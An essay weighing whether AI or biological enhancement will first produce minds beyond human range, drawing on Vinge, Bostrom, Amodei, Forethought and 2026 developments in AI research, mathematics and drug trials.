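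Vinge also predicted that if his singularity was not coming, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Chip progress did slow from the mid-2000s, but AI kept improving through better methods and more spending.

Vinge seems to have been wrong that improving people would be easier than building AI. Chess is a small example. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computer help, which is the sort of teamwork he had hoped for. The combination worked well for a few years, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

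### Why Bostrom expected AI first

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological improvement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Like Vinge, he thought that having several routes made it more likely that one would succeed. He expected AI to be the first to far exceed human intelligence, though he said he could not be sure.

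He reasoned partly by elimination. The steps to emulation were clear, but it needed so much new equipment that he did not expect it soon. Biological improvement was probably feasible and might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive, but each round of improvement through embryos would take a generation. Implants faced the problems of surgery and the brain's limited ability to use more data. Better networks would gradually help groups of people to think. The remaining distance to AI was the hardest to estimate, and he thought it might be short if researchers found the right approach.

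He also compared brains with computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of 2014 ran at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. Programmers can copy software in moments, change it and undo the change. With these advantages, a program that became generally intelligent could soon surpass a brain, although the advantages alone would not make it intelligent.

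Bostrom saw that the routes would affect each other. Researchers with improved genes would be better at every kind of science, including AI, so even a success for biology might bring AI closer. Neuroscientists trying to emulate a brain might learn enough to build an AI before they finished. In both cases, convergence would lead to AI indirectly. His conclusion that AI would probably come first has held up well, though AI has advanced with little help from either mechanism.

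### Six months, four years and a generation

AI now does part of the work of improving AI. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Mathematics has moved just as fast. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong by djbinder in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025.

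In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. That is much faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil claimed for computers in 2001.

A computer can check a proof without waiting for anything to grow, and can often test a new program within hours, but a drug has to be tested in people. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, an experimental treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Starting in about 2019, the company took some 18 months to go from a protein worth blocking to a molecule that blocked it. An early trial in 71 patients gave promising results after 12 weeks of treatment. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, received a dose on 9 September 2026. The lead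 investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if things go well.

The whole process would then have lasted about 11 years, and discovery, AI's main contribution, took up 14% of that time. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, if a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* at 0.14, even instant discovery would make the process only about 1.16 times as fast. Meanwhile, if Epoch AI's trend continued for the three or four years that rentosertib still needs, the cost of a given level of AI would fall by a factor of 2,000 to 29,000.

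Changes to embryos are even slower to take effect, because a child takes some 25 years to become a scientist. AI is moving towards minds beyond the present human range much faster than human biology is.

### AI first, biology afterwards

Many people who once expected the fields to advance together now expect AI to arrive first and then drive advances in biology and nanotechnology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made this case for biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of a very capable AI working as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and expected them to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

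Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence could do: the speed of cells and animals, missing data, chaotic or complex systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. But he argued that much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as CRISPR, which cleverer researchers could have made sooner. He also thought trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorised them within a year.

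The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the size of the benefit compared with the natural variation among patients. A drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many patients. More effective drugs could therefore shorten many trials, though not trials of effects that take decades to appear, as some harms of gene editing might.

Amodei's list of benefits consists mainly of cures, longer lives and better mental health. He thought mind uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but would probably take longer than his timeframe of 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

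*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives a more general argument. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort, which depends on how many AI systems can run and how efficient they are, was growing at least 25-fold a year. Total effort should rise sharply once AI does as much research as people do. To fit a century of progress into ten years, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that decade, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. The paper's conservative projection is a ten-million-fold increase.

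Part of that growth may come from AI improving its own software at an accelerating rate, which requires *r* to exceed 1. The paper estimates from past software gains that the chance of this is roughly even, but the conservative projection does not rely on it.

The paper allows for the need for experiments by multiplying the required effort by ten. Its first answer is that slow fields cannot hold back average progress across fields, since a century of progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation would count even if medicine stood still. That is a fair point about progress in general, but becoming posthuman would require changing the brain, which depends on the slow fields.

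Its other, more useful answer is that with so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each experiment and analysing the results, and could use robots to run more experiments at once. There is already some evidence for this from AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5, when it chose the experiments, got 2.3 times as much out of a given amount of computing as the best of 24 human experts on each task. It is unclear whether this skill carries over to experiments on mice and brain tissue, since a wasted experiment there can take months.

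### Where more intelligence may not help

On Soft Machines, Jones doubts that AI will rescue Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. His doubt applies if the obstacle is physical rather than political. Even then, AI could respond to physical limits such as Brownian motion by changing the design. If diamond machinery will not run in the brain, a good enough designer would look for something softer that does the same job. AI has already made protein design much easier, and protein design is closer to Jones's approach than to Drexler's, so AI might provide medical machines without ever providing the factories or nanobots Kurzweil had in mind. Laboratories would still have to make and test these machines. In the carbon experiments of 2026, a calculation had given the wrong bond as the weaker one, and researchers found the mistake only with the microscope.

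Institutions may be slower than laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that new methods spread only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, and most slowly where mistakes could kill. Hospitals and drug regulators fit that description. Even if an AI wrote an excellent application to edit healthy embryos, officials in the United States would be barred from considering it, and many other countries prohibit the practice outright. Greater intelligence would not remove these legal barriers, although a government that wanted the results badly enough could change the law quickly.

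The AI-first thesis is therefore most convincing for work that AI can do by computing, such as tracing a brain scan or designing a protein. It is less convincing as a guide to when anyone will have a safer way to open a skull, and it gives very little basis for predicting when healthy people will be allowed to try one.

### What would still favour the combined route

Deliberately slowing AI would give biology more time, but the slowdown would have to last about 25 years for one generation of genetically improved children to grow up and become researchers. Governments and companies would have to sustain it against the competitive pressure that Vinge thought would defeat any ban. For comparison, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities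 by two or three days.

A halt to all AI development might not help the combined route, because biologists increasingly depend on AI. It would do better under rules that held back general systems but allowed narrow ones, such as AlphaFold. Pearce's plan to edit the brain with the help of narrow AI would fit such rules.

AI progress might also slow down by itself. Forethought's paper estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before running short of power or hitting other limits. If better software did not then make up the difference, AI might level off while still more useful as a laboratory assistant than as a replacement for scientists. The results of 2026 show little sign of this.

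The preference for human continuity does not depend on which route is faster. People who want to understand more mathematics, or to remember their own lives better, do not gain these abilities when a machine does the work for them. Bostrom defines a posthuman by comparison with present human beings, so a person could still qualify long after AI had become more capable. People who doubt that a computer can be conscious have another reason to prefer improving living brains.

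Such people might well prefer AI to come first, provided that it is safe and works for them, because AI could find the harmful side effects of an implant or edit before they experienced them. They would still have to decide how many years of evidence to wait for, since they would age in the meantime.
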